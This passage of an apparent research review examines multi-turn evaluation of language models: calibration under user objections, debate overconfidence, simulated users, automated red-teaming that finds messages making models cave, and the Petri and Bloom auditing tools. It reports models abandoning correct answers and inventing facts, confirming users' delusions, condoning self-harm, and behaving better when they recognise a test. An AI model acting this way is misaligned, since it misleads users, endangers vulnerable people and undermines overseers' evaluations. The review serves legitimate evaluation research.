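| Llama 8B, P(Sufficient) | 44.2% | 45.9% | 54.0% |
| Llama 70B, P(Sufficient) | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen 72B, P(Sufficient) | 65.0% | 53.2% | 52.0% |

For Llama 8B, a placebo hint that a city has roads raised P(True) more than a real hint did. Across all models and measures in both games, the placebo significantly changed average confidence in 18 of 40 comparisons, and the real hint did so in 27. An evaluator who saw confidence rise over a dialogue could therefore easily credit the evidence when the cause was the dialogue's length.

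A placebo hint takes nothing away from the earlier hints, so ideally P(Sufficient) would not change after one. The researchers, however, count its frequent falls after a placebo in its favour. Llama 70B's drop from 14.3% to 3.0% suggests that the model focuses too much on the latest message instead of judging all the evidence together. Qwen 72B's P(Sufficient) fell even after a real hint, but that figure (51.98%) may be a copying error, because it is identical to Qwen's P(True) before the hint in the same table.

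Confidence also changed when the researchers summarised the same hints in a single message. Accuracy moved by at most 2.2 points in the examples they give, so the two formats would have looked equivalent on accuracy alone, but Qwen 7B's P(Sufficient) on the object game fell from 63% to 13%.

Accuracy held up here, unlike in the sharded tasks of Laban and Hayashi, possibly because the fixed dialogues contain no earlier guesses of the model's own for it to defend or revise. Most real conversations do contain such guesses, and the user may also object.

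### After persuasion

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, by a different Zhang and colleagues, covers conversations in which the user objects. Their measure, ECE@T, is ECE computed only from the answers at turn $T$.

The researchers asked three small models factual questions and then sent each an objection chosen at random from eight types. Some objections expressed doubt, one was an insult, and one proposed a different answer. They calculated each model's confidence from the token probabilities of its answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the error rose between the first and second turns from 6.43 to 26.41 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 24.10 to 33.38 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 10.20 to 15.46 for Gemma 2 9B.

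ECE@T can rise without any change in confidence, so an evaluator who looks only at confidence can miss the increase. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets 70 right. After an objection, it changes 20 right answers to wrong ones but is still 70% confident in every answer. Its accuracy falls to 50%, so its calibration error rises from 0 to 20 points.

In the actual experiment, the conversation seems to have inflated the confidence. The researchers also computed the probability of each second answer given only the original question. Llama's error at the second turn was then 8.13 points, apparently also on TriviaQA, compared with 26.41 when the conversation was included. So the probabilities given the question alone still partly reflected how doubtful the new answers were, but the objection raised them. Part of this increase may be copying, since an answer the user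 has just proposed is easy to repeat.

In conversations where Llama's confidence rose after the objection, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one 23.7% of the time, averaged over three sets of questions. A rise in confidence therefore doesn't guarantee that the model kept a right answer. But without the same percentage for conversations where confidence fell, we can't tell whether a rise makes this error more or less likely.

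Zhang and colleagues improved calibration under pressure by training a small network to estimate confidence from Llama's internal activations at every turn, which reduced the second-turn error on TriviaQA to 2.31 points. In one example, the model names Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster and keeps that answer through two objections, while the estimate rises from 65% to 75%. After another message, the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, and the estimate drops to 44%. The method needs several hundred questions with known answers and access to the model's activations, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

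Results from later turns need more caution because the researchers stopped each conversation when the model first changed its answer. The third turn therefore includes only conversations in which the model kept its answer after the first objection, so a change in ECE@T from turn to turn may reflect which conversations are left.

### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

An objection can lower a model's confidence in its answer, while seeing that answer in the conversation can raise it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by hiding the model's first answer from it. This would be impossible with people, who remember what they said, but a language model retains nothing from an earlier call unless the evaluator includes it in the prompt.

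Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second call, it was given the question again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", along with advice from a fictitious second model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer, and the prompt put the adviser's accuracy at one of six levels between 50% and 100%. This made 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

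Gemma changed its earlier answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and showing it the answer raised its confidence even though this gave it no new information.

Kumaran and colleagues tested simple explanations for Gemma's tendency to keep its visible answers. On a trivial task, they replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and Gemma corrected it 74.5% of the time, so copying alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect also disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. This is good evidence that Gemma favours an answer because the conversation presents it as Gemma's own.

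To judge whether Gemma reacted too strongly to disagreement, the researchers compared it with an ideal observer that applies Bayes' rule. If the model's confidence is $c$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, the new confidence in the first answer should be

$$c' = \frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, as an ideal observer's would, and it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's on average. In this example, Gemma's confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Agreement moved its confidence 1.1 times as far as the ideal observer's, which is about right.

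The 2.58 is an average of ratios, so cases in which the ideal change is tiny may inflate it. The confidence levels at which Gemma gave in are easier to interpret. An ideal observer switches only when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched at much higher levels:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
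| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When Gemma was less than 77% confident, it usually changed its answer if an adviser disagreed, even though the adviser was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two options.

In an ordinary conversation, the model can see its earlier answer, so the two biases partly cancel. After disagreement, Gemma's confidence was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden but 9 points too high when it was visible. A test that always showed the answer would therefore detect only slight overconfidence and miss the two large biases behind it.

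GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones. The researchers couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence because they had no access to its token probabilities. The results may not carry over to a user who presents an argument, because the adviser in these tests is another model with a known accuracy and gives no reasons.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each of its speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning.

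The average bet was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing their opponent's case. It rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. The models never changed sides, so a record of their positions alone would not show this increase.

Checking these bets as forecasts doesn't require knowing who won. Each debate has one winner, so the two sides' true chances add up to 100%. If the bets $p_A$ and $p_B$ are calibrated, then over many debates

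$$\mathbb{E}[p_A + p_B] = P(A \text{ wins}) + P(B \text{ wins}) = 1$$

and the average bet has to be 50%. An average of 83.3% means that the two bets add up to about 167%. One debater in a pair may be right to expect victory, but then its opponent should expect defeat.

In 61.7% of the debates, both final bets were above 75%, which Prasad and Nguyen call a logical impossibility. That is too strong for a single debate, because each model bets after seeing its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both could have good reason to think they have done well. But such cases would balance out over many debates if the models were well calibrated, and they clearly didn't. The average bet is therefore stronger evidence of overconfidence than the share of debates in which both bets were high.

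Differences in ability don't explain the rise in confidence. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponent was equally capable, their average bet still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. A prompt that told models to consider how their opponent could win limited the rise to about three percentage points.

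Some of the overconfidence may come from the set-up. The models had to argue to win, and the prompt told them to think of their bets as dollar amounts, so they may have been staying in role or placing a stake instead of estimating a probability. People show similar overconfidence. In a study cited in the paper, college debaters put their own chances at 65% on average. The AI judges also disagreed with each other and favoured the opposition about 70% of the time, so their verdicts can't show which individual bets were reasonable.

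The debaters' upward drift and Gemma's oversensitivity to disagreement may reflect their different situations. Gemma had answered with a single letter, while the debaters could see whole speeches of their own and had instructions to win. In the coding experiments of Barkan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet models also became more overconfident as their own work accumulated. A researcher could test whether ownership of the speeches causes the drift by crediting both sides' speeches to other models and asking a debater for the same forecast. If its confidence then dropped towards 50%, ownership would be the likely explanation.

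### When the question changes the behaviour

All these methods assume that measuring a model's confidence doesn't change its answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested this assumption on six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The models answered 1,236 yes/no questions about general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. They then received up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, the researchers checked the model's answer with a separate prompt that they left out of the conversation.

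The models gave only an answer in one version of the experiment and also rated their confidence from 0 to 5 in the other. Asking for confidence lowered their average resistance to persuasion in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, although psychological research had suggested that people who reflect on how sure they are resist persuasion better.

The effect varied greatly. With no extra persuasive tactics, Qwen2.5 7B's resistance on the hateful posts fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, while GPT-4o-mini's on general facts hardly changed (84.0% and 82.9%). Resistance rose on all three question sets for Llama 3.2 3B and on two of the three for Mistral 7B, so asking for confidence doesn't lower every model's resistance. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a test with confidence ratings measures the same behaviour as one without them.

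Resistance is measured as 100% minus the share of all questions on which the model went from right to wrong, so questions it got wrong from the start count as resistance. This could distort the comparison. If asking for confidence made a model's first answers less accurate, its resistance could rise for that reason alone. Reporting resistance only for questions the model first answered correctly would remove the problem.

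It is also unclear where the effect arises. If the researchers discarded the confidence checks as they did the plain ones, asking for confidence can't have made the model's later replies worse, so it must have changed the reply to the check itself. An evaluator could test this by asking for the answer and the confidence in two separate copies of the conversation, then comparing the answers with those from the combined request.

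The ratings may still be useful as a warning that a model is about to give in. On questions where the model eventually gave in, its confidence started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell with each message before the answer changed, while it stayed high on questions where the model kept its answer. This fits with the finding that a model can be confident after switching to a wrong answer, because the falling ratings are for the old answer and the high ratings are for the new one. An evaluator who wants early warning should therefore track confidence in the first answer throughout the dialogue, even after the model has abandoned it. Huang and colleagues don't report how often confidence might fall this way without the answer changing, which a developer would need to know before using the decline to interrupt a conversation.

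## Long conversations with simulated users

In most of the dialogues described so far, the evaluator knew the right answer, or at least what position the model should take. Some of the most serious worries about chatbots concern conversations with no answer key. For example, a chatbot may talk as if it had a childhood, or gradually come to agree with a distressed user that self-harm has a spiritual purpose. To find out when this happens, evaluators simulate whole conversations and score the model's behavior.

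In these evaluations, a language model plays a user by following a written persona, which describes the user's background, situation and goal, and often how the conversation should develop. The model under test sees only the user's messages. An LLM judge scores either each reply or the finished conversation. Scoring each reply shows when a problem starts, while scoring the whole conversation can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single reply.

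Two models tested with the same persona soon have different conversations, as in the arguments with a simulated user. A score therefore depends partly on the model that played the user. This problem is separate from how closely simulated users resemble people.

### Chatbots that act like people

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measures how often chatbots behave as if they were human. Its benchmark, AnthroBench, presented at ICLR in 2026, covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, including the use of "I"; claims to have a body; claims to have internal states such as emotions; and relationship-building, such as empathy and validation.

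The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight scenarios, two each for friendship, life coaching, career development and everyday planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and continued each of the resulting 960 conversations for five turns. The tested models were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all from 2024. A program counted first-person pronouns, and three judges from different companies looked for the other 13 behaviours. Each judge rated every message three times for each behaviour, for a total of 561,600 ratings per tested model. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it.

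The four models had similar profiles. First-person pronouns and validation of the user were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of each model's messages. Human-like behaviour was most common in the friendship and life-coaching conversations.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a reason to test over several turns, and it is one, since a single-turn test with these openings would miss many conversations in which the behaviour occurs. But it doesn't show that conversation makes models more human-like. If a behaviour has the same chance $p$ of appearing in every reply, the share of first appearances that fall in the first of five turns is

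$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^5}$$

With $p$ at 10%, the opening turn accounts for 24% of first appearances and later turns for the other 76%, even though nothing has changed between turns. Later turns would account for most first appearances of any behaviour with a constant chance below about 48% per turn.

Models were also more likely to show human-like behaviour in a reply if they had shown it in the previous one. The researchers suggest that such behaviour can set a pattern for the conversation. However, they pooled all the conversations, and a conversation about friendship invites warmth at every turn, so the same result could arise even if no reply affected the next. Replacing single replies, as Li and colleagues did with failed tasks, would help separate these explanations.

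To check whether the benchmark reflects what people perceive, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. Participants rated the first version's human-likeness 4 on average on a five-point scale, and the second's 3.25. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen user of the first version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

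Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program estimated how much each description treated the chatbot as a person. The same calculation gives only 52% for these descriptions, if it covers all 1,101 people. The researchers report that this difference was statistically significant, but a difference that small would not be significant in a sample of this size, so the survey is the stronger evidence.

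The survey supports the idea that these behaviours make a chatbot seem more human. But the researchers made the two versions differ sharply, whereas the four commercial models had similar profiles, so it is unclear whether users would notice the differences the benchmark measures between real products.

Other researchers can apply the definitions to their own conversations. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied the definitions of the 13 judged behaviours to conversations in which simulated users disclose personal matters. Its rates aren't directly comparable with the original ones because it used different conversations and a different panel of judges.

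### Distress with and without delusional beliefs

Five turns are too few to follow a user whose distress gets worse. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, simulated conversations of 16 turns. They collected 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions and had Claude Opus 4.6 recombine features of these cases into 30 fictional people. Each person's delusion had one of three themes: emotional dependence on an AI, an AI that is sentient or godlike, or a spiritual revelation. Qwen3.6-27B played the users, whose distress followed one of three courses:

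| Course | No distress | Mild | Moderate | Moderate, with thoughts of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 turns | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Long moderate phase | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Long mild phase | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Each persona had two versions, one with the delusional belief and one without, that shared the same opening turns and the same course of distress. This matched control is the study's main strength, because without it a poor reply might reflect a general failure to handle distress.

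With a minimal system prompt and a delusional user, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-30B). In the conversations without delusions, the rate was below 6% for every model.

The researchers also recorded whether a model directed the user to professional or social support after the user expressed thoughts of harm. OLMo did so at least once in 66% of conversations without delusions but only 22% of those with them. For Qwen3-30B, the share fell from 37% to 11%. Haiku, GPT-5.5 and Llama 70B directed delusional users to support more often, so an average over all six models would hide these opposite effects. How quickly the distress built up made no detectable difference.

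Aquilina and colleagues describe the failure as a gap between recognising distress and acting on it. When asked to assess the user's distress, the models called it moderate in at least 88% of the last four turns, with or without delusions, which suggests that the delusional wording didn't conceal the distress. But the simulated users were meant to be moderately distressed in all of those turns, so a model that always answered "moderate" would have scored 100%. The assessments also come from conversations in which the researchers asked for them. They show that the models could recognise distress when asked, but not that they recognised it unprompted and then ignored it.

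Asking for the assessment before each reply was not enough to make the four open models safe. In conversations without delusions, it multiplied the odds of a worse rating for enabling harm by 0.36. In conversations with delusions, it multiplied them by $0.36 \times 2.69 \approx 0.97$, which is almost no change. The only method that significantly reduced confirmation of delusions was to have the model assess whether the user was delusional and then write itself guidance for the reply. This method still depended on the model detecting delusions accurately, but OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama 3.1 8B found delusions in 62% of turns that contained none.

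The judge model was closely related to Qwen3-30B, one of the tested models, but two other judge models led to the same main conclusions. Human raters agreed with the judge much more on safety than on empathy. The comparison between prompting methods is less reliable than the matched control because each method changes the replies, which change what the simulated user says next. Aquilina and colleagues suggest replaying identical conversation histories under each method.

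Researchers can also measure changes in the simulated user. In *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-nano imitated real Reddit users based on five of their posts and talked with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased when the posts came from people who often wrote in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations. It stayed level or declined when the posts came from people who wrote about subjects such as cooking and engineering. GPT-5-nano may have caused some of the increase by exaggerating the style it was imitating. But adjusting the chatbot's replies to the level of delusion-related language at that point in the conversation reduced the increase, so the replies seem to matter too. The researchers make no clinical claim.

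### The turn of the first breach

A failure rate doesn't distinguish a model that fails after two messages from one that fails after fifteen. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, therefore recorded when a model first overstepped a boundary in a conversation about mental health. They tested three models with 50 fictional patients. GPT-5.2 played the patients and judged the replies. Breaches included promising that everything would be fine, taking on the role of a therapist, presenting the chatbot as the patient's main support, and condoning self-harm. Each conversation ended at the first breach or after 20 turns.

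In one version, the patient followed a path the researchers had set in advance. In the other, GPT-5.2 also planned each message in response to the model's last reply, focusing on any sign of weakness. The breach rates were almost the same, 87.3% on the fixed path and 88% under adaptive pressure, but breaches came sooner under adaptive pressure, at turn 4.64 on average compared with turn 9.21.

These averages leave out the conversations without a breach, which can make a model that often holds out look worse. On the fixed path, Grok-3 had the lowest breach rate but also the earliest average breach. One remedy is to count every unbroken conversation as 20 turns. If $b$ is the share of conversations with a breach and $\bar{t}$ is the average turn of those breaches, the adjusted average is

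$$\bar{T}_{20} = b\,\bar{t} + 20(1-b)$$

| Model | Breach rate, fixed | Average turn, fixed | Adjusted, fixed | Average turn, adaptive | Adjusted, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.1 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.8 | 11.2 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.7 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

After the adjustment, Grok-3 and Gemini perform equally well on the fixed path, and DeepSeek performs clearly worse. All three models still breach earlier under adaptive pressure.

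However, part of the difference between 9.21 and 4.64 comes from the scripts. The fixed paths begin slowly by design. In one, the patient spends the first six messages on matters such as busy café shifts and trouble with a roommate. A late breach on such a path partly reflects when the patient starts to ask for something risky, and doesn't prove that the model's resistance weakened. Making the same risky request at turn 2 and turn 12, with neutral conversation before it, would test this more directly.

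The breach rates also need careful interpretation. About half of all breaches were excessive reassurance, which could encourage an anxious person to keep seeking certainty but is a much less serious failure than condoning self-harm. In the adaptive version, the same GPT-5.2 agent planned the pressure and decided whether it had worked. The researchers reviewed conversations from 20 of the profiles by hand to check that the recorded breaches met the criteria. They say their results do not estimate the risk to real patients.

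*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) also found that when users persist with harmful requests, a safe first reply does not guarantee safe replies later.

### Searching for failures automatically

Adaptive pressure uses what the model has just said, but the simulated patient doesn't improve from one conversation to the next. A search program can. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared three ways of finding messages that make a model fail:

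- Prior knowledge: people or a language model write the tests without consulting the tested model.
- Offline data: a model learns from a stored collection of the tested model's replies to other messages.
- Live replies: a model writes a message, sees whether the reply counts as a failure, and learns to write more messages like the successful ones.

For the live method, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the tested model failed. They applied the methods to three tasks. In one, the tested model should keep a right answer when the user disputes it. In another, it should respect a preference that the user stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction. The third checks whether it produces harmful text. Averaged over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the methods found failures in these shares of attempts:

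| Method | Gives up a right answer | Ignores a stated preference | Produces harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | 4.4% | 25.0% | not tested |
| Tests written by a prompted model | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline data | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Live replies | 45.1% | 19.3% | 77.0% |

Huang and colleagues write that the live method succeeded where fixed tests found few failures or none. This holds for the disputed answers, where the fixed tests found no failures in three of the five models, but not for the stated preferences, where they found more failures than the live method in three models and on average. That fixed set had only 20 conversations, so each one counts for five percentage points. The live method's averages are also slightly inflated, because the researchers tried two versions and used the better result for each model.

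In one failure, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open. The simulated user said that three sources disagreed, and the model kept its answer. The user then insisted angrily that Alexander Zverev had won, and the model apologised, agreed and invented a score for the final. Qwen3-8B had passed every fixed test of this kind, yet the search made it fail in about half of its attempts. A perfect score on a fixed test therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped making the error.

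But a success rate of 45% doesn't mean that models give up 45% of their right answers in ordinary use. Suppose that messages come in several kinds, that the model fails on kind $k$ with probability $f_k$, and that this kind makes up a share $u_k$ of what users write and a share $s_k$ of what the search writes. Then

$$F_{\text{use}} = \sum_k u_k f_k, \qquad F_{\text{search}} = \sum_k s_k f_k$$

The search changes $s_k$ to maximize its total, so it ends up producing mostly the kinds of message on which the model fails most. If a model fails on half of all angry false corrections and on nothing else, a successful search will give a failure rate of about 50%, however common those messages are in ordinary use. The failure rate in ordinary use is 0.1% if one message in 500 is an angry false correction, and 10% if one in five is.

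Huang and colleagues found that their search settled on a single pattern for each task. Such a search is efficient at proving that a weakness exists, but poor at showing how many different weaknesses there are. A search also exploits errors in the scoring. For the disputed answers, the reward depended on matching text such as "I made a mistake", so a reply that apologised in those words but kept the right answer could count as a failure. Someone has to read the successful conversations before treating them as evidence about the model.

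### Petri, Bloom and the tests before a release

Developers use simulated conversations to examine models before release. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which a researcher writes a short instruction and an "auditor" model turns it into a conversation. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of any software tools the tested model tries to use. It can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 qualities by default, including deceiving the user and self-preservation. One sample instruction is for the auditor to play a hospital patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them, without saying anything clearly implausible.

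Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. Five models from three companies each served as auditor and judge, which gave each tested model 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best on most of the qualities. Anthropic makes both the tool and one of the two leading models, so the mixture of auditors and judges is an important safeguard. Even so, Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

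Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they average over many instructions that aren't meant to produce the behaviour being measured. Comparisons between models are more informative. The results also depend on the auditor. Early versions sometimes pressured the tested model into behaviour that matters only if it arises naturally, and sometimes stopped after one refusal. Anthropic improved this balance but still calls it imperfect.

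Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, measures one behaviour in depth, whereas Petri explores widely. The researcher describes a behaviour, and models then analyse the description, invent scenarios, act them out with the tested model and score the transcripts from 1 to 10 (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

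To check this measure, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models secret instructions to show one of ten odd traits. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the same model without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The result depended heavily on which model acted out the scenarios. For the trait of becoming ever more enthusiastic, the altered and ordinary models' scores differed by about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 acted out the scenarios and by one point when GPT-5 did. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the simulated user was bad at bringing out the behaviour.

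AI companies publish the results of such tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For the Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 cards, Anthropic used its auditing agents to look for scheming, self-preservation and awareness of being tested. Anthropic later said that Petri had been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, including its 2026 releases up to then. The assessment compares the new model's behaviour across simulated scenarios, and Anthropic recommends using Petri for relative comparisons like this. The UK's AI Security Institute has also made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as independent.

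Comparing an old model with a new one is fair only if both respond to the simulation in the same way. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and Anthropic thinks this made some of Sonnet 4.5's scores look slightly too good. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced measures to make the tests harder to recognise, along with 70 new scenarios. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which runs the tests with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model has in actual use.

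## Checking the tests against real people and real conversations

Testing a model in the software people normally use it through makes the setting more realistic, but the user is still a language model. To find out how much this matters, researchers have repeated simulated tests with people and compared simulated conversations with recorded ones. Some have replaced the simulated user with messages that real users had previously written.

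### Customers played by people and by models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with real people. In τ-bench, a model with access to a database and a set of company policies handles airline bookings or retail orders. Each task describes what the customer wants, and at the end a program checks whether the database is in the expected state. The researchers recruited 451 adults, had three people play the customer in each of 165 tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2, and a repeat with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent produced a similar ranking of the customer models.

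The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more details at once and rarely complained. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulated customer would supply a full name, email address and order number.

To measure the difference, Zhou and colleagues compared how often each kind of behaviour occurred. If its rate is $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, the similarity is

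$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of 7 out of 100. Polite messages made up 49.0% of GPT-4o's and 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of 48. The User-Sim Index averages these similarities within four groups of behaviours, then averages the four results with two more scores. The first measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The second measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and it falls as the average gap between them on tasks of similar difficulty grows.

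| Customer | Style | Information given | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Success gap in points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
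| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |

The first row compares groups of participants with one another, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to it, and more capable models weren't reliably better at playing the customer. But the index combines measures that matter for different purposes. Style accounts for about 42% of DeepSeek's shortfall and success rates for only 4%. GPT-4o has a lower index than DeepSeek, yet its success gap is almost as small as the gap between groups of people. The overall difference in success can't exceed this average gap, so GPT-4o changed the agent's success rate by at most about 10 points.

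Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to the simulators' cooperative habits. This is plausible, but no experiment tested the habits one at a time. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to write like a user, gave nearly twice as many identifying details per message as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. The researchers think UserLM was bad at following the complicated role-play instructions. The human participants were also playing a role, and if some misread their instructions or forgot a condition, the agent would have failed for a reason that wouldn't arise with a real customer, who knows what they want.

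The program's verdicts are doubtful. Participants considered the task a success in about 71% of the conversations the program failed and 67% of those it passed, so the verdict barely predicted whether the customer was satisfied. Later audits found faulty tasks in this version of τ-bench, which may explain some of the disagreement.

A language model was no better at replacing people's ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than participants did, which is 55% of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic customer by describing their findings in its prompt. On 50 tasks, some of its habits became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the success gap grew from 18 points to 29.

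### Does a detailed persona help?

If a simulator raises every agent's score by about the same amount, an evaluator can still use it to tell which agent is better. Zhou and colleagues couldn't test this, because their participants talked to only one agent. For *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine older assistants, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. The participants solved a maths problem with the assistant as tutor or wrote a document with its help, and then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o later played the user on the same tasks, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants. For each kind of task, the researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level (for maths) or document type (for writing).

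When the simulator knew only the task and some background, the rank correlation between its groups' ratings and people's was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a detailed profile of the person it was imitating raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70. The best profile for tutoring described how the person interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification. For writing, including what the person knew and wanted also helped. In tutoring, the average simulated message shrank from 90 words to 24, closer to the human average of 16.

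However, GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator had to reproduce. A person may keep asking for clarification because the tutor explains badly. Their profile would then reflect the tutor's quality, which could make the simulator's ratings match people's more closely. A fairer test would take the profile from one conversation and use it to predict the same person's rating of a different assistant.

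People also differ a lot from one another. When two participants worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, they gave different ratings in 85% of pairs, and only one reached the right answer in 35% of pairs. A single typical simulated user can't reproduce this variety, which is a good reason to use many profiles.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* that a more specific persona can make a simulated user less like a real one. Their framework, realsim, compares simulated users with about 1,000 real conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs, covering 16 subjects from nutrition to job applications. A model summarised the user's task in each conversation, and seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Three models played the user both as "a human user" and as an invented person suited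 to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

Liu and colleagues compared how often different things occurred in the two sets of conversations. For categories such as kinds of feedback or personal information, they used the total variation distance. If category $k$ has share $p_k$ in the real conversations and $q_k$ in the simulated ones, the distance in percentage points is

$$100 \times \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

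and 0 means that the shares are identical. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The simulated users wrote far more:

| Simulated user | Words, generic persona | Words, specific persona | Distance on personal information, generic | Distance on personal information, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 524 | 49.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 2,102 | 58.0 | 91.5 |
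| Gemma 3 | 309 | 412 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

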